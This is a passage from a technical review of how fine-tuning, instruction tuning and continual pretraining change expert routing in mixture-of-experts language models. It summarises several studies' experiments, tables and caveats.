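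The inference is weakest when fine-tuning pushes hidden states in directions that were rare before. Π comes from the base model's hidden states, so the last term may no longer be negligible. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the words of ordinary text, the hidden states lined up less well with the router, and its highest probability fell. Flatter probabilities suggest smaller margins, so unfamiliar text may be easier to reroute, although they did not measure that.

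### How the router itself learns

The terms with ΔW depend on how a training signal reaches the router. The set of experts chosen by top-k selection stays the same under small changes in the logits, then changes abruptly. Its derivative is therefore zero wherever it exists, so the router gets no gradient from the choice of experts and learns only through the weights applied to their outputs.

Let q be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's output *y*, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry of *y*. For a selected expert *l*, differentiating the softmax gives

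∂L/∂z_l = g_l q · (E_l(h) − y)

Gradient descent raises an expert's logit if moving the mixture's output towards that expert's output would lower the loss. *VER* (2025) derives this for a robot-vision model, but the algebra is the same in a language model.

In the original toy layer, expert 1's output of (1, 0) and expert 2's output of (0, 2) were combined into *y* = (0.62, 0.76). Suppose the loss would fall if the first entry of *y* were larger, so that q = (−1, 0). The gradient is −0.24 for expert 1's logit and +0.24 for expert 2's, so a training step raises the first logit and lowers the second. Expert 3's logit gets no update from this token because the layer never computed expert 3's output, though it might have been better than either of the others.

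Expert 3 can still be selected without any evidence that it helps, because its logit started only 0.1 below expert 2's and a few steps that lower expert 2's logit would be enough. In models that apply the softmax to all experts before selecting, an unselected expert's logit does receive a gradient, −g_l q · y, but this gradient doesn't depend on what that expert would have produced. *VER* calls such updates weak and indirect, and notes that a useful expert may never be selected again.

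Tokens also affect each other's routes because they share the rows of *W*. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a token with hidden state *a* changes row *l* by −η (∂L/∂z_l) *a*. This changes another token's logit for that expert by −η (∂L/∂z_l)(a · b), where *b* is the other token's hidden state. The more closely the two hidden states align, the larger the change. Training on one kind of text can therefore reroute text that was never in the fine-tuning data.

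The experts' own weights get a gradient only from the tokens they process. He and colleagues write the average gradient of expert *i* as

pᵢ × (average gradient over the tokens that select expert i)

where pᵢ is the probability that a token selects it. An expert with a pᵢ of 0.1% learns from about 1,000 tokens in every million, and one with a pᵢ of 25% learns from 250,000. When He and colleagues compared gradients during training, ordinary experts had consistently smaller ones than experts they had forced to be always active. Rarely selected experts should therefore stay closer to their base-model weights, though perhaps not in strict proportion. Common optimizers rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size, and that offsets part of the difference.

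DenseMixer, a fine-tuning method that He and colleagues used for comparison, runs every expert during training. Its backward pass treats top-k selection as if it had let every expert through, so every expert's output contributes to the router's gradient. That gradient no longer matches what the model actually computed, and training DeepSeek-V2-Lite took 2.4 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Both DenseMixer and ordinary fine-tuning shifted the router's probabilities well away from the base model's.

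### What load balancing adds

A load-balancing loss gives the router a second reason to change, unrelated to the quality of the answers. If f_e is the load on expert *e* and p_e is a token's softmax probability for it, the loss pushes on logit *l* in proportion to

p_l (f_l − Σₑ pₑ fₑ)

The sum is the average load on the experts, weighted by this token's probabilities. An expert's logit falls if its load is above this average and rises if its load is below it. This applies to unselected experts too, although the effect is weak for any expert with a small p_l.

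Proposition 2 of Wang and colleagues describes what this pressure does over a long training run. They model each hidden state as h = μ + ξ, where μ is a direction common to all tokens and ξ is what distinguishes one token from another and averages out to zero. When the logits are small, the softmax is approximately linear:

softmax(z)ₑ ≈ 1/E + (zₑ − average logit)/E

ξ averages to zero over all tokens, so only Wμ can make the average load uneven. If Wμ were (1, 0, 0, 0), for example, every token would be pushed towards expert 1. The load is even only if all the entries of Wμ are equal, in which case μ doesn't affect which experts are chosen. A router trained for balance must therefore become insensitive to μ, the part its inputs have in common.

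The proof assumes small logits, a simplified version of the loss, and a router trained for balance alone. In a real model, Wang and colleagues expect the router to weaken the shared direction without cancelling it. They found this pattern in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing loss. Its hidden states grow more alike with depth, but after layer 11 its router outputs do not. Moonlight and Trinity Mini, which were trained without such a loss, showed no such weakening. However, those two models also used a different optimizer, and Trinity Mini's hidden states did not grow more alike with depth, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

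Proposition 2 also suggests that drift may depend on the direction in which fine-tuning shifts hidden states. Fine-tuning on one format or subject may add much the same vector to every token's hidden state. A balanced router has already learned to ignore the old shared direction, so a vector along it should have little effect on routing. A vector in a new direction would raise the scores of the same few experts on every token. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* found a common shift of this kind when context was added in a dense Gemma model, which has no experts. The average shift across examples accounted for most of the change in early layers, even when the added context was meaningless padding. Whether fine-tuning shifts router inputs in the same way remains untested.

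Developers who fine-tune have to decide whether to keep the balancing loss. Routers already spread narrow data unevenly across experts. In the conventional mixture-of-experts model that Chu and colleagues trained alongside NESTOR, almost every layer spread pretraining text nearly evenly. On code and German text, though, a third to a half of the experts in some layers got less than half of an even share. A balancing loss on such data works against the base model's routing. This would explain why Moonlight kept fewer of its base model's routes when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it with the loss.

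Dropping the balancing loss may also help the model learn. He et al. fine-tuned two models on a small set of mathematics problems and averaged each model's scores on seven tests. Removing the loss raised the average from 65.3 to 70.4 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 56.4 to 59.0 for Qwen1.5-MoE. These scores don't measure routing. Without the loss, traffic may concentrate on a few experts, which the loss was designed to prevent.

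### Counting changed routes with the router frozen

Chu and colleagues ran the most direct test of the W Δh term. Their conventional model has 2.4 billion parameters, about 500 million of them active per token, and selects 3 of 24 experts per layer. After pretraining, they trained separate copies on books, mathematics, code and German, using 0.5 billion tokens of each. They trained everything in one version, and in the other they froze the router matrices and balancing biases and switched off the random noise that their routers use in training. They then ran about 2 million held-out tokens of the new material through the model from before and after this training, and counted how often the selected set of experts differed. They did the same for the three kinds of router in NESTOR, and for models trained further on ordinary pretraining text.

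| Routing decision | Changed, routers frozen | Changed, everything trained | Changed by more pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional model: experts | 21.7% | 30.7% | 11% |
| NESTOR: columns | 4.7% | 13.7% | 2% |
| NESTOR: experts common to all columns | 15.6% | 24.4% | 8% |
| NESTOR: experts within a column | 25.8% | 32.6% | 15% |

When the router is frozen, routing can change only because the router's inputs change. In the conventional model, this effect (W Δh) alone changed 21.7% of routes. Training the routers as well raised the figure to 30.7%. The two runs learned different hidden states, so the ratio of these figures, about 70%, is not the share of ordinary drift caused by hidden states. The other weights may change more when the router is frozen, to compensate.

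The last column is a baseline in which the subject matter stayed the same during further training. Half as many routes still changed in the conventional model, so a good part of the movement comes from further training of any kind.

A set counts as changed if even one of its three experts differs. If 21.7% of sets changed, the per-token overlap could therefore be anywhere from 78% (every changed set lost all three experts) to 93% (each lost only one). It is probably closer to 93%, because the lowest-ranked expert changes easily.

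Chu and colleagues did one run per setting on a small model, so their exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. One layer of the conventional model was also abnormal from the start, with two experts each selected by about 70% of tokens. With all four kinds of router, however, freezing reduced the changes but did not prevent them.

### Changing the context and leaving every weight alone

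*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* goes further and freezes the whole model, so Δh can come only from the surrounding text or vectors that attention brings in. The study used three methods to adapt Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b to labeling abusive online comments. The first searches automatically for a better text instruction. The second, prompt tuning, learns vectors that stand in for extra words at the input. The third, prefix tuning, learns vectors that attention in every layer can read. For each method, the study compared routing on the words of the comment itself, which stayed the same throughout.

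They measured the change in routing as the total variation distance between expert loads before and after. On Qwen, a rewritten instruction moved only 3 to 4% of the load at any depth. The learned vectors moved 11 to 17% in the first quarter of the layers and 5 to 8% in the last quarter. On gpt-oss, the large late-layer shift from prefixes moved the comment's tokens towards the experts the unadapted model uses when writing its own reasoning and answers.

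Routing changed more for individual tokens than these loads show. With 500 learned vectors, prompt tuning replaced an average of 21% of the eight experts that Qwen had selected for each token, and prefix tuning replaced 22%. Across all tokens and layers, at least one of the eight experts changed 87% of the time with prompt tuning and 90% with prefix tuning. The top-ranked expert changed 37% and 40% of the time, so the changes were not limited to near-ties between the lowest-ranked selected experts and those that just missed selection.

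Most of this rerouting seems to have been a by-product of the tuning. The researchers recorded the adapted model's routes for the user's message and forced the unadapted Qwen to follow them. Prompt tuning had raised the labelling score (F1, where 1 is perfect) by 0.37, and using its routes alone recovered none of that gain. Prefix tuning had raised the score by 0.35, and using its routes recovered 0.03, nearly all of it from the weights on the experts' outputs. Changing only which experts were chosen did no better than swapping in the same number of experts at random. The test didn't change the routes for the answer, so routing could still play a larger role there.

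The same paper also reports the reverse experiment, which trained only Qwen's router matrices on 1,000 labelled comments. In the lowest layer, Δh is then zero and Δz is exactly ΔW h. In higher layers, Δh comes only from lower routers changing which experts run and how much each contributes. The score rose from 0.46 to 0.80, close to the 0.81 to 0.83 that the learned vectors reached, while only 8% of the load moved between experts. This smaller routing shift, trained for the task, accounted for nearly all of the improvement, whereas the larger shift caused by changed inputs did little for the task.

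## How much does instruction tuning change which experts are used?

Only a few studies compare a base model directly with its instruction-tuned version. Most find that the model uses the same experts heavily before and after instruction tuning. In one newer model, Instella, the ranking of experts by number of tokens received changed noticeably. None of these studies reports how many of its original experts each token kept, so a good deal of rerouting could have occurred even where the totals stayed stable.

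### A Qwen model before and after chat training

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of expert usage, as part of a framework they call SPARCOM. They compared Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B with its chat version. Both models select 4 of 60 experts in each of their 24 layers. The test set has 1,200 instructions, 200 for each of six types of task. The researchers took half from public datasets and generated the other half with DeepSeek-R1.

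The researchers ran each instruction through both models and correlated the two models' expert usage frequencies as described earlier. Each model has 1,440 frequencies, one per expert (24 layers of 60 experts). The results are averages over the instructions of each type.

They also compared neurons. For each instruction, they listed the neurons active on the largest share of its tokens, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The Jaccard index of the two lists is the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one.

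| Type of instruction | Correlation of expert usage | Jaccard index of top neurons | Approximate share of top neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.91 | 0.44 | 61% |
| Code | 0.93 | 0.53 | 69% |
| General questions | 0.94 | 0.59 | 74% |
| Text generation | 0.92 | 0.53 | 69% |
| Mathematics | 0.91 | 0.51 | 68% |
| Summarization | 0.92 | 0.50 | 67% |

The last column shows the share of each list that also appears on the other, calculated from the Jaccard index *J* as 2*J*/(1 + *J*), assuming the lists are of equal length.

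Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not significantly change how much the model relied on different experts. They suggest that neurons inside the experts may have contributed more to the better performance.

As further support, the paper lists the five most used experts for each type of instruction, and 25 of the 30 entries are the same in both models. This adds little, because the lists give each expert's number but not its layer. Expert 52 in one layer is a different network from expert 52 in the next, so a total for "expert 52" combines the usage of unrelated experts.

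### How much rerouting a correlation of 0.92 could hide

Usage frequencies can stay the same while individual tokens trade experts, as the swap example earlier showed. Short texts leave less room for this. For a single token, the correlation is just per-token overlap on a different scale:

r = (overlap − k/E) / (1 − k/E)

If a model routes each token to 4 of 60 experts, a correlation of 0.92 for a single token would mean that the token kept 92.5% of its experts. When usage is counted over many tokens, an expert can lose one token and gain another, which leaves its total unchanged.

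The instructions in this study were short. One is a nine-word trivia question, and if the expert counts cover all 24 layers, they imply that no type of instruction averaged more than about 40 tokens. The correlations are therefore less likely to be misleading than a total over a large body of text.

They still leave room for some change in expert selection. Suppose an instruction has 30 tokens and some experts in a layer are so much more popular than others that the standard deviation of their expected usage equals the mean. If fine-tuning redrew a quarter of each token's experts at random, favoring popular experts, the correlation would fall only to about 0.92. Under these assumptions, the Qwen result is compatible with roughly a quarter of selections having changed, or far fewer.

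The high correlation across fine-tuning doesn't come merely from a few experts that are used heavily for every kind of text. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing expert usage across 300 instructions within the chat model. Usage correlated much more weakly between instructions of different types than between instructions of the same type.

A stricter baseline is the correlation in expert usage between two different instructions of the same type. If two unrelated mathematics problems correlated at about 0.9 in the chat model, a correlation of 0.91 for the same problem before and after fine-tuning would mean that fine-tuning shifted usage about as much as changing the problem did. Similarities that high do occur between different texts. In the base version of Moonlight, Lee and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between average expert usage in responses about mathematics and in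 responses on general topics, and 0.79 for the prompts. These are cosine similarities, which tend to be higher than Pearson correlations on usage frequencies, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

The study also covers only how the two Qwen models route instructions, so these correlations would not reflect a larger change in how they route responses.

### Whether neurons change more than experts

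The Jaccard index of 0.5 for neurons and the correlation of 0.92 for experts are not on the same scale, so they can't be compared directly. The Jaccard index depends on a cut-off, so a neuron that drops just below it counts as lost. The correlation uses every expert, so a small change in any one of them barely affects it.

The neuron lists also depend on routing, because Zhang and colleagues count a neuron as active on a token only if the router selected that neuron's expert. Suppose an expert processes 10 of an instruction's 20 tokens and one of its neurons is active on all 10, so the neuron's frequency is 50%. If the expert receives only 6 tokens after fine-tuning, the frequency falls to 30%, even if the neuron is still active on every token the expert receives. With a cut-off of 40%, the neuron would no longer be on the list. Some of the apparent change inside experts could therefore be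 a change in routing.

Models without experts show similar neuron turnover. The Jaccard index was 0.56–0.62 for Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 0.51–0.59 for the 13B version, and 0.38–0.43 for Mistral-7B. The Qwen model's 0.44–0.59 falls within this range, so there is no sign that its stable routing forced its neurons to change more.

The list of top neurons also varies with the text sample, even within a single model. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their contributions in six released models, including the Qwen chat model. Two sets of documents on the same subject shared 58–74% of their top neurons, compared with 15–24% for sets on different subjects. The Qwen pair shared about 61–74% of top neurons before and after fine-tuning. The two studies score neurons differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that fine-tuning changed the list about as much as switching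 to new text on the same subject would.

Zhou and colleagues also measured experts and neurons on one scale. They gave every checkpoint of OLMoE and Instella the same plain text without a chat template, using 64 documents from each of eleven subjects. They added up the neuron scores within each expert to rank the experts as well. The table sets the median correlations for experts, between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning, beside the neuron correlations given earlier:

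| Model | Experts | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.989 | 0.972 |
| Instella | 0.915 | 0.853 |

So neurons changed more than experts, as Zhang and colleagues suggested, but the gap is much smaller than it appears from comparing 0.92 with 0.5. The difference between the two models is larger than the difference between experts and neurons in either model.

### Instella, where token counts moved more

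An expert's importance in this study combines how many tokens it receives, the weights the router gives it and the size of its neurons' activations. An expert could therefore lose tokens and keep its rank by contributing more to each one. Token counts are closer to what Zhang and colleagues measured, and for Instella, the ranking of experts by token count changed more than the ranking by importance. Averaged over layers and subjects, the rank correlation between the base and fine-tuned models was 0.79 for token counts, 0.91 for expert importance and 0.85 for neuron importance.

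In Instella, the ranking of experts by tokens received changed more than the ranking of neurons, the reverse of the pattern reported for Qwen. The expert ranking can change even if few tokens moved, because when a layer spreads its load fairly evenly, many experts have nearly equal counts and small changes can reorder them. Instella has only 64 routed experts per layer, so a few swaps in rank matter. A Pearson correlation or the share of load that moved would show whether the changes were large.

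Zhou and colleagues also split the change in neuron importance into a shift in how much whole experts contribute and a redistribution among the neurons within each expert. During Instella's supervised fine-tuning, the redistribution within experts made up a median of 57% of the combined size of the two, compared with 62–71% in the model's other stages, before and after. Most of the change during supervised fine-tuning was still within experts, but the shift between experts made up a larger share than in any other stage.

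Instella's neuron ranking changed more during supervised fine-tuning than during either of the two stages that led to the base model, where the mean correlations were 0.92 and 0.93.

Neurons' specialization by subject hardly changed. The gap between same-subject and different-subject overlap stayed at 48 to 49 percentage points in all six of Instella's released checkpoints. Instruction tuning changed which neurons mattered most without making the model noticeably more or less specialized, so checking only whether experts were still specialized would miss the change.

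### Other direct comparisons

The remaining evidence is limited. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) reports almost identical routing in Mixtral-8x7B with and without instruction tuning. It mentions this in passing, to justify using base models in its main experiments, and gives no figure. Mixtral selects 2 of 8 experts, so two random selections would share a quarter of their experts on average. The result may not carry over to models with many small experts.

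Su and colleagues found the same critical experts before and after post-training, but they looked only at the few experts with extremely large activations. Both versions of Mixtral have only one such expert, expert 3 in layer 1. In the instruction-tuned version, its largest activation is 5,600, while no other expert exceeds about 300. An expert with such a lead could still rank first after large changes elsewhere in the model, so its stability is weak evidence about the other 255 experts.

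### Fine-tuning on a single subject

Controlled experiments can measure more than comparisons of released models can, because the researchers know exactly what changed. But these researchers usually train on one subject, while developers train general assistants on a mix of many subjects.

When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Moonlight on code without a load-balancing loss, each token kept 48% of its experts. They also trained the base model on 20,000 mathematics questions and answers for five epochs. The result was nearly the same, with 47% of experts kept and 32% of the load moved between experts.

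This is a much larger change than the Qwen correlations suggest. Hidden swaps can't explain all of it, because the total usage of Moonlight's experts also changed substantially. The two models have different routers, and Lee and colleagues measured routing on both questions and answers, using text from the same source as the training data. The studies don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

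The size of the routing change also didn't match the change in general ability. Moonlight's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 26% before fine-tuning. It fell to 14% after training on mathematics but rose to 56% after training on code, although routing changed by almost the same amount in both cases. Guessing would score 25%, so much of the difference probably came from whether the model gave its answers in the required format rather than what it knew.

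Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, studied whether fine-tuning leaves a recognizable pattern of expert usage. They fine-tuned four models (TinyMistral, OLMoE, Phi-3.5-MoE and Mixtral) using two datasets, one of about 20,000 short programming tasks and the other of about 37,000 long clinical guidelines. They froze the routers and used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

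They call the usage frequencies of all the experts on a dataset its "signature". To see how many examples are needed for a reliable signature, they computed it on random samples and correlated it with the signature from a much larger sample. On the programming tasks, fewer than 100 examples were enough for three of the models, while Mixtral needed about 1,000. Beyond 1,000 examples, the correlation was at least 0.98 for every combination of model and dataset.

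This consistency makes usage frequencies practical to measure, but it isn't evidence that fine-tuning created the pattern, because averages would also stabilize in a base model as the sample grows. Comparing models before and after fine-tuning is more informative. Wang, Li and Li did this for Mixtral on the programming tasks and for OLMoE on the clinical guidelines, training the attention weights, the experts or both. In each case, the signatures of the three fine-tuned versions were more similar to one another than to the original model's. The training data therefore shifted expert usage in a broadly similar direction, whichever weights were trained.

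Training the attention weights changed expert usage the most, and training only the experts changed it the least. When attention was trained, the changes were concentrated in the first 4 and last 8 of Mixtral's 32 layers and the first 3 and last 5 of OLMoE's 16. When only the experts were trained, the changes were spread more evenly across layers.

This pattern arises partly because the experts run after the router in each layer, so training only the experts can't change routing in the first layer. Wang, Li and Li argue that changes to the experts have little effect on routing in general, but that may be too strong, because the experts' outputs feed into every later router. Their comparison doesn't show how much routing would change if both kinds of training altered the hidden states equally.

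The signatures are also not very distinctive. After fine-tuning on the programming tasks, TinyMistral and OLMoE used similar experts for those tasks and for GitHub code that was not in the fine-tuning data. A signature can therefore help identify the subject of the training data, but someone relying on it could easily pick the wrong dataset. In TinyMistral, which has only six experts per layer, even the signatures from before and after fine-tuning were hard to tell apart. Two of its experts were already heavily used in most layers before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning mostly affected those two.

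## What do new languages and domains do to routing?

Training Moonlight on 20,000 mathematics problems changed about half of the experts each token was routed to. Continual pretraining on a new language or on code uses far more text, often tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. In the most detailed study of how this affects routing, Thérien and colleagues found that the amount of change in their models depended on the layer and on whether the new training data included some of the old data.

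### From English to German or code

The mixture-of-experts models have about 2 billion parameters, roughly 500 million of them active per token. Each model first trained on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then on 200 billion tokens of either German web text or code. English text repeated from the first stage, a practice called replay, made up 40% of the German run and 30% of the code run.

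The researchers tried two designs, one with 31 small experts and one with 8 large ones, and two ways of balancing the load. They compared routes in the model that performed best overall, which used small experts and was trained with a load-balancing loss. This model selects 3 of the 31 experts for each token and also has a shared expert.

In the second stage, this model's loss on German fell from 3.37 to 1.10, while its loss on English rose only from 2.65 to 2.69. The code run was similar, with the loss on code falling from 3.72 to 0.92.

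To see how routing had changed, Thérien and colleagues ran 20 million tokens of held-out text through the model from before and after the second stage. The model has 24 layers, numbered from 0. The earliest layers kept the fewest of each token's experts, layers 2 to 13 kept the most, and layers 14 to 23 kept slightly fewer than those. The pattern was broadly the same for German and code.

The earliest layers changed most, which is surprising because changes to the hidden state can build up from layer to layer. If this buildup were the main cause of drift, the top layers should be the least stable, since the lowest router has only the token embeddings, one attention step and a normalization before it.

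Word pieces shared by English and German could explain part of this. The string "die" is a verb in English and a form of "the" in German. In the first layer, the hidden state contains little context, so a router may treat the two uses almost alike, and training on German would then reroute the English verb too. In later layers, attention has added enough context to separate them. This is only a guess, but it fits the next result and how slowly routing in OLMoE's first layer settles during pretraining.

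Thérien and colleagues measured how consistently words in English text still went to the experts that had mainly processed them before. This vocabulary specialization fell noticeably in layers 0 to 4 and barely changed in layers 5 to 23, so a description such as "this expert receives family words" would be most likely to become inaccurate in the bottom five layers.

Above layer 13, agreement fell slightly, but vocabulary specialization did not. Both can be true because the specialization score doesn't account for context, so it can stay the same when an expert loses some occurrences of a word and gains as many others. Each token also uses two other routed experts, which can change without affecting the score for the word's main expert. A description of an expert based on its words can therefore stay accurate even if the expert starts receiving those words in different contexts.

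Pairings between experts changed most in layers 0 and 1, and somewhat more in layers 13 to 23 than in the middle layers. The change also spiked at layer 18 in every run, which the paper does not explain.

### What replay preserves

Thérien and colleagues also trained a model on German with no English replay. Its agreement with the original routes was 10–15% lower in every layer than with 40% replay. It also had the lowest vocabulary specialization in layers 0 to 4 and the largest changes in which experts were activated together.

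The difference in route agreement was modest, but forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on English text, differed 28-fold. Loss rose by 1.055 without replay and by 0.037 with it. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, therefore nearly tripled without replay and rose by about 4% with it.

The researchers suggest that large changes in the early layers may be linked to forgetting. That is possible, but the comparison can't show which causes which. Without replay, the model isn't trained to stay good at English, so attention, experts and routers can all change. The two runs also had different amounts of German, because replay replaced new data. A 200-billion-token run with 40% replay has only 120 billion tokens of German.

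Dense models, which have no router, also forget. A dense model with about the same computation per token, trained on the same mix of German and replayed English, had a forgetting score of 0.066, higher than the mixture-of-experts model's 0.037. Thérien and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixture-of-experts model's larger total parameter count.

A forced-routing test like the one Sakthivel and colleagues ran for quantization would help show whether rerouting contributes to the forgetting. The test would make the model trained without replay use its old routes on English text. If its loss recovered, rerouting would be a cause of the forgetting. If the loss stayed high, the damage would be mainly in the other weights. The old routes could also increase the loss, because the experts have since adapted to different inputs.

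### Why a balanced load is weak evidence

When training switched from English to German, some experts in the models trained with a load-balancing loss suddenly received far more than their share of tokens. The load evened out again within 500 training steps, which is about a billion tokens, or half a percent of the second stage. The switch hardly affected the models balanced with Sinkhorn, a procedure that adjusts the router's scores directly, but their load was less even than that of the other models once those had recovered.

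This recovery doesn't show that tokens went back to their old experts, because maximum routing imbalance doesn't track individual tokens. The batches were also English before the switch and largely German after it, so most of the later text had no earlier routing to return to.

The load-balancing loss doesn't reward keeping the old routes either. A router that picked experts at random for every token would spread the load evenly but would keep only 9.7% of the old selections.

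The model trained without replay is a real example of the same problem. On held-out English text, the load on its busiest experts was only slightly higher than before the German stage, except in the first layer. Yet it had rerouted more tokens than the model with replay and had become much worse at English. Someone who monitored only the load would have missed both changes. An even load is still useful in practice because it keeps these models fast.

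### Seven languages at once

A model that has seen mostly English tends to route other kinds of text unevenly. Thérien and colleagues found that expert loads in their English-only models were least balanced on German and code, and Chu and colleagues found the same in their own model. Further training can even out the loads, but it doesn't necessarily give each language its own experts.

Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, expected that it would. They continued pretraining OLMoE's base model on 35 billion tokens, drawing documents evenly from English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. For each language and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over 500 held-out documents to get a usage profile. They then measured each profile's entropy, or spread, and the distance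 between different languages' profiles using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that is zero when two profiles match.

In the base model, other languages had narrower profiles than English, especially in the middle and later layers. They also used largely the same experts as one another. In the final layer, OLMoE in effect had one routing pattern for English and another for all the other languages.

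After the multilingual training, the other languages used a wider range of experts, though still not quite as wide as English. The distances between languages shrank slightly in the first layers, stayed about the same in the middle, and grew mainly in the last few. English remained distinct from the other languages. Contrary to their hypothesis, Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the training broadened expert usage without separating the languages, except near the output.

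These profiles don't show how many tokens changed experts. They include the probability the router gives to experts it doesn't select, so a less confident router would produce a more spread-out profile even if every token kept its experts.

The load-balancing loss may also account for some of the spreading. Khandelwal and colleagues kept it on during the multilingual training, and it penalizes overloaded experts, which discourages routing six languages to the same few. A run without this loss would show how much of the spreading comes from learning the languages.

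The training also made the model worse at English, which still made up about a seventh of the documents. English perplexity rose from 12.5 to 13.4, an increase of 0.07 in loss, and accuracy on the English part of Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, fell from 59% to 39%. The paper calls the losses in English modest, which is fair for perplexity but not for a 20-point drop in accuracy. None of the other six languages gained more than 6 points on the same test. The study doesn't examine whether rerouting contributed to the drop.

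### Shared words or shared scripts

Khandelwal and colleagues also asked why some pairs of languages use similar experts in the final layer. They added seven languages to the comparison, including Marathi, Slovak and Dutch, which had not been part of the multilingual training. The best predictor of similarity was vocabulary overlap, the share of word pieces two languages have in common. Languages with more overlap tended to use more similar experts, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between overlap and the distance between routing profiles.

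Measures of similarity in grammar, sound, geography and language family did worse. Geography did best of these, with an absolute correlation of 0.46, while language family reached only 0.11. English and Dutch belong to the same family but share only about 9% of their word pieces, and their routing differed considerably. Hindi and Marathi share over 90% and had very similar routing.

The Hindi and Marathi figure probably reflects a shared script more than shared words. Both languages use Devanagari, and OLMoE's vocabulary of about 50,000 entries suits English best. It likely breaks Devanagari text into short fragments, most of which almost any two languages in that script would share. The base model's perplexity was only 3.2 on Hindi, compared with 12.5 on English. A model trained on little Hindi could hardly predict whole words that well, but short fragments are much easier to predict.

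A final-layer expert that seems to specialize in Hindi may therefore be receiving tokens written in Devanagari, whatever the language. Comparing how the model routes Hindi text in Devanagari and the same text in Latin letters would help separate the two explanations.

### Does drift grow with depth?

Thérien and colleagues found the most rerouting in the earliest layers, while Khandelwal and colleagues found the main change in the last ones. Both can be true because the first study measured whether tokens changed experts, and the second measured how similarly the languages were routed. Suppose that in the first layer, all English and Finnish tokens that used expert 1 switch to expert 2. They have all been rerouted, but the routing of the two languages is as similar as before. Early layers can therefore change a great deal without becoming more specialized by language.

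*SAME* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that drift is weak in early layers and grows with depth, but its model isn't comparable to the others. The researchers froze LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a dense model that answers questions about images, and added small trainable modules to its feed-forward layers as experts, along with a router to weight them. These experts have no roles from pretraining to lose, and the frozen network around them limits how far the hidden states can move.

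The evidence that routing changes more in deeper layers is also indirect. Xie and colleagues trained the model on a sequence of eight tasks and plotted the weight each of eight experts received on four of those tasks. In layer 0, the weights were nearly even on every task. In layers 10 and 20, different tasks favoured different experts. The plots show that routing depends more on the task in deeper layers, but they don't show whether the routes for a given input changed more over time in those layers.

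Even the dependence on the task doesn't increase steadily with depth. On the first task, the most heavily weighted expert received 0.225 of the weight in layer 10 but only 0.148 in layer 20, close to an equal share of 0.125.

*SAME* is therefore closer to the comparison between languages than to Thérien and colleagues' before-and-after comparison. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also compared languages, and found that models route English, Chinese and Arabic most similarly in the middle layers.

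| Study | What it compares | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thérien and colleagues | Routes before and after training | Most change | Least change | Slightly more change than in the middle |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | How training changes the distance between languages | Shrinks slightly in the first layer | Little change | Grows |
| *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* | Similarity between languages | Lower | Highest | Lower |
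| Xie and colleagues | Differences between tasks, in added experts | Almost none | Clear | Clear |

In all three comparisons between kinds of text, routing in late layers differs with the kind of text, but the results for early layers conflict. *Understanding Multilingualism* found that routing in early layers also differs between languages, whereas the multilingual version of OLMoE had its smallest distances between languages in the first layer. The conflict could come from the choice of languages, the models or the measures, which all differ.

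Only the study by Thérien and colleagues directly measures how drift varies with depth in pretrained experts, and it covers one model design and two new kinds of text. The early-layer result is plausible but needs repeating on a larger model. It may not apply to reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own answers rather than on a large new corpus.

### When the experts change instead

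*SAME* is more informative about whether a model forgets because inputs reach the wrong experts or because the experts themselves have changed, since Xie and colleagues tested the two causes separately.

One test combined the experts and hidden states from the end of the first task with routers from later in training. Routing overlap with the original was 0.91 to 0.93, and accuracy on the first task fell by 0.8–2.1%, so changes to the router alone can cause some forgetting. The overlap didn't fall steadily as training went on, and was about the same after the eighth task as after the third.

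In the other test, the researchers kept the experts from later in training and retrained only the router on the first task. Accuracy still didn't return to its original level, and it was especially low with the experts from just after the second and fifth tasks. They conclude that the experts had lost some of their ability to do the first task.

Part of this loss may come from answer formatting. The first task, a set of science questions, requires a capital letter as the answer, while the answers in the second and fifth tasks are mostly lowercase. Xie and colleagues analyzed the errors of the ordinary method without their safeguards and found that 70.6% of the answers that were correct in substance after the second task were marked wrong only because the letter was lowercase. The experts from those two stages may have learned to write in lowercase without losing much knowledge of science.

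Pretrained experts can also change internally while routing stays fairly stable. Zhou and colleagues found this during OLMoE's pretraining, as described earlier, and in OpenMoE, another open model, where 22 of 27 cases were confirmed on fresh text. In every confirmed case in both models, importance shifted more within experts than between them.

Changes within experts accumulate over pretraining. Between the first and last checkpoints that Zhou and colleagues compared, the rank correlation of neuron importance was only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE. Continual pretraining uses the same next-token objective on different text, so it seems likely to change experts in similar ways. High route agreement in layers 2 to 13 after training on German would therefore be evidence about which tokens those experts receive, but not about what they compute.

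### A case from forecasting

Large routing drift also occurs outside language models. In *AME-TS*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast time series, such as daily sales. These models cut each series into short stretches, which serve as tokens. They fine-tuned the models on M5, a set of about 30,000 Walmart sales records that was not in the pretraining data. On a fixed sample of 1,000 series, they tracked how often each token's top-scoring expert was the same as before fine-tuning.

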